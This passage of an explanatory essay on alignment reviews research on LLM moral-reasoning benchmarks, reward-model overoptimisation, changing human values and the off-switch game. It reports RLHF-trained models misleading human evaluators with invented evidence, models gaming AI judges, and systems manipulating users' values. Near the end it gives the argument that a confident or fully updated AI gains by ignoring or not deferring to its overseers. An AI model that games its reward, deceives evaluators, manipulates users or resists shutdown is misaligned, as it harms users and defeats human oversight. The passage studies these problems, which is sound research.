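*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that the benchmark underrates the models. Zhu and Lazar had three leading models write criteria for 100 dilemmas, as the philosophers had done, and the models' criteria covered 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' criteria. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. After AI models rewrote these, the average score of 13 models' answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3 out of 100.

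More general criteria are easier to meet, so part of that rise was to be expected. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, almost as high as Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2. Language models can evidently name the relevant considerations easily, but a test that barely separates these two models can't show much about how well they weigh those considerations. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method can't check whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning before it.

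The original scores don't show that models reason worse than people, either. Chiu and colleagues had experts write high-quality analyses of 30 of the dilemmas, each about 500 words long, and these scored only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) also reaches an optimistic conclusion. Morally irrelevant details changed how many moral features eight models listed, but had little effect on what those features were.

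Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, instead examined verdicts by asking five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, which of two violations, such as physically harming someone and being disloyal, was morally worse. A single model's answers could form the kind of circle that Dong and colleagues described in pooled choices, and no set of scores can fit such a circle.

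Each model judged 12 sets of violations, one for each combination of six severity levels and two option orders. Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking when a bare majority for the higher-ranked violation in each pair was enough, but only eight did when the requirement was 90%. Only 13 sets fitted the pattern that would be expected if the models were switching between several consistent rankings, as someone who sees both sides of a question might. Reversing the order of the options changed the pattern of judgments for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one case, Grok went from ranking physical harm as the worst of seven violations to ranking it as the second least bad.

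When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study had ranked these two the same way. Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artefact, which seems only partly right. Averaging over the two orders removes an unwanted influence, much as Goldberg's formulas removed the inconsistency of tired psychologists. Averaging over severity is harder to defend, because a terrible betrayal may be worse than a slight injury.

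The models also had to answer without reasoning first, which is a serious limitation when the question is about reflection. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that researchers had not yet systematically studied how reasoning affects current models' moral verdicts.

Wording can matter even more than order. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine leading models in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent detects a leak at an industrial site but has been told not to intervene until lawyers review the matter. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario that differed only in wording, and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of severity. The change in wording altered how often a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points, and no model behaved coherently in all three jobs.

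That figure is the most extreme result, and three scenarios is a small sample. Libert and colleagues nonetheless suggest that alignment can't yet meaningfully apply to such agents. Hardly anyone in the kidney study was fully consistent, so by a similar standard alignment might not apply to people either. But those participants wavered mostly on close calls, whereas a model that almost never acts under one wording and almost always acts under another is nearly certain both times.

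### Prediction, optimisation and authority

Barnett was largely right about how well language models predict ordinary judgments, but his critics had never expected that to be the obstacle. Whether models can predict considered judgments is still an open question, because none of these tests compares a model's answer with what people concluded after reflecting. The criteria in *MoReBench* come closest, since a second expert reviewed each set, but they describe what a good analysis should mention, not what anyone decided. Soares may be right that everyday answers reveal little about where reflection leads. But that doesn't show that language models would predict reflection badly, because they have also been trained on a great deal of moral argument, including many people's accounts of how they changed their minds.

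The critics have the better case on optimisation. Barnett himself expected that a specification of only human quality could have strange flaws when a superintelligence optimised for it to the extreme. The effect of wording shows how this could happen with much weaker systems. Suppose a language model rejects a bad plan under four wordings out of five. An AI that learns to use the fifth wording will get the plan approved every time. Developers could score each plan under several wordings and keep the lowest score, which would help until the AI found phrasing that worked on all of them. Yudkowsky would not put a model of how people talk about morality in charge of a superintelligence in any case, and would rather give it goals such as having a low impact on the world. Barnett's plan is more convincing for a shopping assistant, whose reward model would be under far less optimisation pressure.

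Neither side paid much attention to authority. Barnett's standard, "about as good as humans", concerns accuracy, and accuracy alone doesn't confer authority. Soares argued that an AI should defer to careful people and not to a language model's picture of them, because small errors in that picture could compound into very different conclusions. This argument is also about accuracy, and it gets weaker as models improve.

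The legibility that Barnett emphasised gives people some control, since they can read a verdict and dispute it, but the reasons a model gives are not reliably the reasons for its verdict. Haas and colleagues (2026) warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without any stable underlying commitments. If it can justify any option equally well, a reader won't notice when the order of the options determined its choice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another concern Haas and colleagues raise, that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. This is useful to someone who wants to hear the arguments on each side, but someone who lets the model decide may get a different answer by rewording the question.

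## What happens when a system optimises the learned score

An AI can benefit from a mistake in its reward model without intending to, for example when rewording a bad plan gets it approved. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them. Underrating an output does less damage because it only makes that output rarer. A reward model can therefore be right about almost everything people normally see and still be a poor target for optimisation.

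*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example. A system gives one of three outputs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. Suppose only the rare output has this feature (an invented detail), so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Over the outputs the system normally gives, reward and quality have a correlation of 0.82, which looks reassuring. The table shows the results of the usual training objective, where β is the penalty for drifting from the starting system.

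| Training | Share of the rare, bad output | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.47 |

The system improves with light training against this reward model, but heavy training leaves it worse than it was at the start.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

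When the system generates n samples and keeps the one with the highest score, the gain in true quality follows

R(d) = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting system, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. For this method the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with the number of samples. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the curve looks like this.

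| Samples to choose from | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The peak is at d = a/2b, which is 2 here, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Ten samples give most of the benefit, and the curve is so flat near the top that taking seven times too many samples loses only 5% of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which can move a system much further from its starting point, followed a slightly different curve, d(a − b log d).

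Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An output that scores 2 points above average then has an expected quality only 1 point above average, but higher scores still mean better outputs on average. Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because optimisation produces outputs unlike the ones the reward model learned from. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model scores longer answers higher even when the extra length has stopped helping.

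A feature can improve a reward model's predictions and also make the model a worse target for optimisation. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) tested ten language models on Anthropic's comparisons. The models scored below 0.74 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. Adding four features, including reply length, raised the best result to 0.84. But a system can easily make its replies longer without making them better.

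Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models, and their main finding has held up on newer ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern is consistent across methods and model sizes. It also describes reward models that reason before they score. These models predict preferences better than those that score immediately, but the advantage shrinks, and often reverses, when a system trains against them.

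Later work has also clarified how the amount of data matters, which Gao and colleagues couldn't describe neatly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developers allow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the best achievable gain by only about 41%. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. For the smallest reward models, plain log M fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the square root.

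In both experiments, "true quality" was the output of another reward model. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out a second source of overoptimisation, the gap between what raters choose and what they really want. That gap is most of the problem when the goal is to match considered judgment. Quick approval might still be rising after approval on reflection has begun to fall, as happened with the shopping assistant that lied about 8K screens.

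### Low error, high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that low error on the training data does not guarantee low regret after optimisation, where regret is how far the optimised system falls short of the best it could have done. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of reward models for robots, cites this result as a reason not to rely on prediction error.

Developers measure error on average over the training data, while regret depends on the outputs the system ends up giving. In the earlier example, the score is right for 99 outputs in 100 but ranks the remaining, bad one first. If the score overrates that output by 1 point, the average error is only 0.01, yet a system that always gives the highest-scoring output will give only that one. A stricter limit on the average error would rule out this particular failure. But a language model has so many possible outputs that most have practically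 no chance of appearing in the data, and an error on one of those adds almost nothing to the average.

The drift penalty discourages outputs that the starting system rarely produces. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the penalty helps depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa et al. prove that, with heavy-tailed errors, some systems get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting system and being no more useful than it was.

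For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². A system could give outputs with errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred and otherwise behave as before. This would raise its average reward by at least 10, with a divergence of only about 0.08. If it instead gave outputs with errors above a million one time in 100,000, its average reward would also rise by at least 10, but the divergence would be about 0.00015. The penalty for behaviour this rare is tiny, however extreme the reward.

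If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, quality rises without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with extreme scores. Outputting the best string they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, with a divergence of 13, about the same divergence as choosing the best of 1.7 million samples. So heavy tails don't seem to have been a problem for these models. Independence is less plausible, because a reward model that overrates flattery, for example, makes its largest errors on flattering replies, which are often worse.

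### The 2026 theorem on fragile values

Developers can prevent infinite rewards by capping the score, but Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a capped score can still lead to the worst possible outcome. They imagine researchers who train an agent, check that its value function closely matches the human one, and then let it optimise the world. As the agent's power grows without limit, it becomes nearly certain to bring about the states it values most. They call the agent's value function *catastrophic* if bringing about those states reduces human value to its minimum, whatever method the agent uses to optimise.

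Their simplest setting has finitely many states, none of which people consider perfect. A catastrophic value function can then pass the check if it allows a mistake about even one state. In their railway example, an agent controls two switches, and people value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 has made only one mistake. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and a single mistake could still make the value function catastrophic.

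The result is less bleak if many states would fully satisfy people. A catastrophic value function would then have to be wrong about all of those states too, because otherwise the agent might choose one of them. If a tenth of all states were perfect, a catastrophic value function could pass a check only if the check allowed mistakes on more than a tenth of all states.

For a continuous world, the theorem has no such exception. Let the human value function be any continuous function with values from 0 to 1, and suppose the check guarantees that the agent's function differs from it by more than α with probability less than β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic function passes. The main idea of the proof is to copy the human function and add a spike that reaches 1 at the point people value least. The spike can be thin enough to pass the check, and a sufficiently powerful agent ends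 up at that point.

Cross et al. also consider an agent that cares about everything people care about but weighs those things differently. A restaurant agent might value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet serve as many meals as possible and leave customers thoroughly dissatisfied. This can happen whenever people would hate one of the efficient trade-offs, in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse.

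The theorems show that catastrophic functions exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues admit that the function with the spike is not very natural, and expect the most natural functions that pass a strict check to be well aligned. Estimating the likelihood would require a theory of which functions training tends to produce, and they don't have one. The theorems also concern what happens as a system's power grows without limit. A spike that covers a billionth of all states is no danger if a system tries a thousand options at random, but a system that could reason its way to the spike would not need many tries. Finally, the theorems assume that people have a fixed value function, which is doubtful if reflection can change what people value.

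### Learning to mislead the evaluator

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the optimised outputs exploited another model's mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether the outputs would also fool people. They used learned reward models to train one language model to answer questions about long stories. They trained another to write programs, with a reward that depended on passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. People then had 3 minutes to judge each answer or 10 minutes for each program.

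Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of such answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on each program after the model was trained (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazier. But the trained model supported its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and its wrong programs were harder to read. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's failed the first one. On the benchmark's more thorough tests, the trained model's program passed 27% and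 the untrained model's passed 58%.

A later attempt to replicate the story experiment failed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never received the stories at all. The language model could therefore learn only to make its answers sound right. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

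Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human part of the study. They say they would be somewhat surprised if similar cuts to the input explained most of the programming result. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They defend the setup as realistic because many developers cut their inputs short and people with limited time can't check a long article either.

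The critics are right that the story experiment doesn't show what ordinary training does when the reward model can check the answer. In that case, being correct is probably the easiest way to get a high score. But a reward model fitted to quick ratings isn't trained on what people would conclude after a week's thought. On questions that need that kind of thought, it is in an uncomfortably similar position to the reward model that never saw the stories.

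AI judges can be exploited too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a language model trained against a judge that reasons before choosing between two answers. The model learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements, which its own answer then met. GPT-4.1, which was not the training judge, tended to mistake these requirements for the user's and prefer that answer. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be able to manipulate a reward model, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

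### What a person can reject

Optimisation also produces new cases for people to think about. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. If a rater had preferred several replies that apologised for a mistake, and then read a hundred that apologised for nothing, they would probably conclude that they had liked the honesty about the mistake and that an apology by itself is worth little. Rawls described this kind of revision, in which a person changes a principle to fit their judgments about particular cases.

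A fixed reward model can't revise its standard in response to the outputs that standard produces. Its parameters don't change while another system trains against it, so it scores the hundredth apology much as it scored the first. Predicting the rater's earlier choices more accurately wouldn't help much, because the rater made those choices before seeing what the standard led to. Developers could ask a language model whether an output meets the standard in a silly way, and it would often answer correctly. But if that answer became part of the reward, training would start to optimise against it too.

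However, people can reject only the problems they notice. Someone who reads a hundred needless apologies will see that something has gone wrong, but Wen and colleagues' evaluators often saw nothing wrong with a well-argued false answer. Training on human approval favours outputs that don't look strange, which are less likely to make people reflect.

### Fresh labels, ensembles and milder optimisation

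The most direct remedy is to collect fresh human labels on the system's new outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that spreading the same amount of reinforcement learning over k such rounds adds b × d × log k to the final quality. Going from one round to three therefore helps as much as going from three to nine. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and that the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

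The labels in those simulations came from another gold model, whose standard never changes. People could do better, because they might revise their standard after seeing the new outputs, or worse, if they rate the outputs quickly and the system has learned to persuade them. If an automatic update replaces the people, nobody can revise the standard. For example, the proposed remedy for the apology problem adjusts the reward model using the internal states of the system in training. This may help the reward model keep up with the system, but it provides no new information about what anyone values.

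Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported good results with labels from a gold model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human labels and found several real cases of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains both results. A large ensemble cancels its members' independent errors but keeps any bias they share, just as averaging many people's ratings does. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single one, but with enough training the reward still rose while accuracy on maths problems fell.

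For considered judgment this is a serious limit, because reward models fitted to the same quick ratings will share whatever those raters got wrong.

A reward model can also represent its own uncertainty. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) describe each reply by a set of non-negative factors and multiply each factor by a weight to get the score. Both the factors and the weights have probability distributions instead of fixed values. The method favours using only a few factors, which should discourage the model from relying on superficial ones such as length. They report that it substantially reduces overoptimisation compared with strong alternatives. But the model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it still can't separate features that always occurred together in that set. People would re-enter the process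 only if developers sent them the cases the model was unsure about.

Developers can also stop optimising early. Gao and colleagues found that the drift penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping sooner. Aouad and colleagues' result suggests stopping when the divergence reaches a limit that grows in step with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. For best-of-n sampling, that means the number of samples can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. This rule needs no further human judgments, but it comes from experiments with a gold model, and quality as measured by considered human judgment may peak earlier.

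Developers would have to ask people to find out whether true quality has fallen. In the worked example, true quality is 0.05 lower with 1,000 samples than at its peak. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, developers would need about 6,300 considered ratings of each version for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. A loss this small hardly matters. The drop at 60,000 samples is 0.34, and about 140 ratings of each version would give the same chance of detecting it.

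Mild optimisation changes how the system uses the score. Cross and colleagues recommend *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 10% of the options a safe starting system might produce, weighted by how likely that system was to produce them. This makes any bad output at most ten times as likely as it was under the starting system, so a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance rises to at most one in 100,000, even if the reward model ranks it first. A system that took the best of a million samples would pick that disaster 63% of the time.

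A quantilizer gets a lower score on average than a system that picks the highest-scoring option. If scores follow a bell curve, a random pick from the top 10% averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for the best of 1,000 samples. Quantilizing also helps little when bad outcomes are common to begin with. A quantilizer that picked from the top half of the four railway settings, all equally likely at the start, would still cause the crash half the time. People influence the method only through what they taught the starting system.

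Collecting fresh labels is the only one of these remedies designed to have people judge the system's new outputs, but considered judgments are too expensive to collect for every output. Developers would get the most from these judgments by asking people to reflect on the outputs that training has pushed to the highest scores. Mistakes in the reward model do the most harm there, and those outputs are also the most likely to show people that they had chosen the wrong standard.

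## Human values that change after the reward model is trained

A reward model goes out of date even if no system ever optimises against it. It records what people judged up to the day developers stopped collecting comparisons, but people keep reconsidering their judgments after that. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her fast food.

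Alice may have learned new facts, perhaps from a blood test showing that she doesn't have the condition she was worried about, while her values stayed the same. She may instead have revised her values after deciding that looking after her health was crowding out too much else. Or the assistant may have altered her values. In Carroll and colleagues' version of the story, developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries satisfied her more than encouraging healthy habits did. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

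A reward model should respond differently in each case. If it takes the blood test as an input, it may already give the right score. If Alice has revised her values, it needs new judgments from her. If the assistant changed her, her new judgments are part of the harm, and fitting the reward model to them would make the harm permanent. But Alice places the same order for fast food in all three cases, so the order alone can't distinguish them. The cases also overlap, since a good tutor changes what pupils care about largely by teaching them facts, and hardly anyone objects to that.

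### Whose values count

The usual mathematical model of an AI's decisions has states of the world, actions, probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate things, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ. Developers then have to decide which θ should evaluate each step. Over H steps, three obvious choices are

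initial values: the sum of R(action at step t, judged by θ at the start)

current values: the sum of R(action at step t, judged by θ at step t)

final values: the sum of R(action at step t, judged by θ at the end)

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to normal when the system stops. Normal Bob rates each conspiracy theory −100 and being left alone 10. Conspiracist Bob rates each conspiracy theory 100 and being left alone −100. The table gives the totals over ten steps, starting with normal Bob.

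| Values that count | Never showing them | Always showing them | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 100 | −1,000 | Never |
| Current | 100 | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | Always |
| Final | 100 | 1,000 | Always |

If Bob's current values determine the score, turning him into a conspiracy theorist loses the system 100 on the first step and gains it 100 on each later step, so its total is positive from the third step. If his final values determine the score, the total is positive after one step, because Bob judges the system after it has changed him.

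Optimizing for Bob's initial values gives the better result here only because he didn't start out as a conspiracy theorist. If he had already been one when developers collected his judgments, the system would keep him that way, and would pull him back if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Optimizing for people's initial values can also push them away from those values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition gets him to take up poetry and keeps him at it even after he finds he hates it.

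The three choices (current, initial and final values) each resemble an existing method. Recommender systems that learn from each click roughly follow current values. Developers who fit a reward model once and then train a chatbot against it over long conversations would follow initial values. Ordinary RLHF for language models is closest to final values, because raters judge a reply after reading it, so a reply that persuades them gets a higher rating. A single reply will rarely change anyone's values, though, so in short exchanges the danger is mostly that replies will distort people's beliefs.

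Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each has a serious flaw. A system that plans only one step ahead has less scope to influence people, but it will still choose clickbait because the reward is immediate. Using the values a person would have had without the AI protects Bob but still pushes Derek into poetry. It also rules out the AI helping anyone improve on how they would have developed by themselves. Treating one set of values as the correct one requires someone to choose it. The most cautious objective allows only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of values the person might come to have. Under this objective, the AI does nothing in Bob's case, and it would probably do nothing in many real cases too.

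All these objectives have the most trouble with a second example, in which the rewards are exactly the same as in Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She gives nudges a reward of −100 when she is tired, but when she is energised she gives them 100 and thinks the AI should nudge her even when she is tired. Any rule that uses only the reward functions must treat Diana like Bob, so it either nudges her and shows him conspiracy theories or does neither. Many people would want the nudges for Diana but not the conspiracy theories for Bob. They would probably point out that conspiracy theories are false, or ask whether Diana had signed up for the trainer, but the reward functions include neither fact. Developers could add such facts to the model for a simple case like this, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could do so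 for a system that deals with every part of life. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose values count.

### Judging from a later standpoint

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so developers should govern that influence rather than try to eliminate it. Their system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over a whole trajectory, meaning everything that happens to the person and their preferences during a period. It must also stay within five limits. One of them, *reflective endorsement*, requires that

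D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where τ is the trajectory, θ_T is the person's preferences at its end, and D is how dissatisfied they are when they look back. D is high if they would rather have had some other trajectory that was readily available.

This limit would rule out Derek's life as a poet, because he regrets it, but not Bob's conversion. After ten steps Bob is glad to be a conspiracy theorist, so D is low. The test only catches influence that people come to regret, so it misses successful manipulation, which also wins later approval. Using approval as a limit is still safer than using it as a goal, because the system gains nothing by pushing approval beyond the threshold.

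Kanwal and Tran rely on another limit, *bounded influence*, to prevent manipulation. It compares the preferences a person is expected to have with the system to those expected under some baseline, and caps both the size of each shift and the total over time. If the two Bobs are a distance of 1 apart, ten steps as a conspiracy theorist add up to 10, so a total budget of 5 would stop the system halfway. The same budget would also stop Diana's trainer. Kanwal and Tran reply that the baseline can vary, and that in education, for example, it might be a human tutor. If Diana's baseline were a human trainer, an AI that nudged her about as often would use almost none of its budget. That seems sensible, but it lets whoever chooses the baseline decide which influence is legitimate. The formula also compares only average preferences, so a system that flipped a coin and pushed a moderate voter to one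 political extreme or the other could leave the average unchanged and use none of its budget.

*Epistemic integrity*, the limit that best separates Bob's case from Diana's, forbids the system to make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate. It would stop a system from feeding Bob falsehoods but would let a trainer tell Diana that exercise may give her more energy. It is less useful when nobody says anything false. For example, a companion app could get someone to care less about their friends just by always being available and pleasant. The last two limits might help a little here. They restrict conflict between a person's short-term wants and longer-term commitments, and favour keeping options open when the system is unsure what the person wants. Kanwal and Tran present all this as a sketch, without experiments, and leave the baseline, the distances and the tolerances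 for others to settle.

### Evidence on values getting stuck

If people learn values from AI systems that learned them from people, a society's values could stop changing. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of tests for methods meant to prevent this. They fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3 on text from each century from the 13th to the 21st, 38 gigabytes in all, producing 18 models to stand in for people of each century. They summarised each model's values as 19 numbers, based on its answers to moral questions. In the tests, an AI system moves forward a century at a time, learning from each period's model. One test measures how closely it follows the values of the day, and another measures how well it anticipates later ones. In a third, the AI also influences the simulated people, because their model is trained on its outputs.

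The researchers compared retraining in every century with methods that also project past changes forward. With RLHF, the best projection method anticipated later values better than retraining did, scoring 29.5 against 23.3. With a method that learns directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, retraining scored slightly higher, 31.7 against 31.3. The direct method also beat RLHF in 13 of 15 matched comparisons. They suggest this may be because a reward model adds biases from its own starting point, but they describe all their results as exploratory.

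The historical models are a weak stand-in for historical people. Nearly all the text is in English, and each model started as a modern one already trained on a huge amount of recent writing. The researchers found that the models could reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. The scoring also counts closeness to later centuries as progress. Slavery ended partly because people argued about it, but conquest and propaganda have also changed values, so a system that predicts the next century's opinions isn't necessarily predicting what people would conclude on reflection.

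Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied the feedback loop itself. In their mathematical model, many users and one AI try to estimate the same unknown number. Every user makes fresh, noisy measurements and also hears the AI's estimate, which the AI has formed from all the users' estimates. Users treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own earlier views twice. Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each user, λ₂ how much each user trusts the AI, and N − 1 the number of users. Each trip round the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

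(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the number of users multiplied by the trust in each direction is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If the product is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the new evidence never corrects chance errors from the early rounds. With 100 users, trust of 0.09 each way gives 0.81, and the group approaches the truth. Trust of 0.11 each way gives 1.21, and the group becomes very confident in a false answer.

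Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to put less trust in each member of a group as the group grows, so that threshold may be less alarming than it looks for an AI with millions of users. The result also assumes that nobody corrects for the double counting. The model concerns a quantity with a true value, so it applies to moral views only by analogy.

They also simulated the loop with written opinions. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, each started with an opinion from a Reddit debate, such as one on whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy summarized all the opinions for the group, and the hundred then updated their views according to how far the researchers had told them to trust the summary. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. People would probably converge less,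 because the simulated people shared the leanings of a single model and received no new evidence between rounds.

In the third part of the study, Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in the messages of 167,062 people across 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT. Over the year, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. They also examined three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, and the trend in their main measure turned downwards each time. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures of diversity trended downwards after updates, but only two did so significantly.

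This is interesting but weak evidence for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred, and something else may have changed around the same dates. The measure also tracks what people typed rather than what they valued, so someone who stops asking ChatGPT about religion may have as many religious doubts as before.

### An AI that asks first

An AI could stay unsure about human values and keep checking them instead of predicting how they will change. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) is a simple model of why it might do so. A robot can take some action, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to allow the action. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know how good the action is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states explicitly that the person in the model does know.

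Suppose the action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If the robot acts without waiting, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it waits, the person allows the action if it is good and vetoes it if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Waiting gains 6, the expected harm the veto prevents (0.3 × 20). As the robot becomes more confident that the action is good, there is less expected harm to prevent. The last column shows what happens if the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time.

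| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting alone | Asking someone who is always right | Asking someone who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.90 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

When the robot is 99% confident, asking an infallible person gains only 0.2, so even a slight delay could outweigh the benefit. If the person is wrong more than about 2% of the time, the robot expects to do better by ignoring them.

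This holds whether or not the robot's confidence is justified. If the true chance of harm is still 30% but the robot believes it is 1%, asking is worth 6 but the robot estimates its value at 0.2. A system that treats an ordinary reward model's single score as the truth has no reason to ask.

### Fully updated deference

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute about this between MIRI and the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors. Russell's group favours AI that learns human preferences instead of starting with a fixed goal. MIRI's objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference. People could argue that an uncertain AI should let them switch it off because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But the AI would do better to learn this by observing them and then carry on. Once it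 has learned all it can, it has no more reason to defer.

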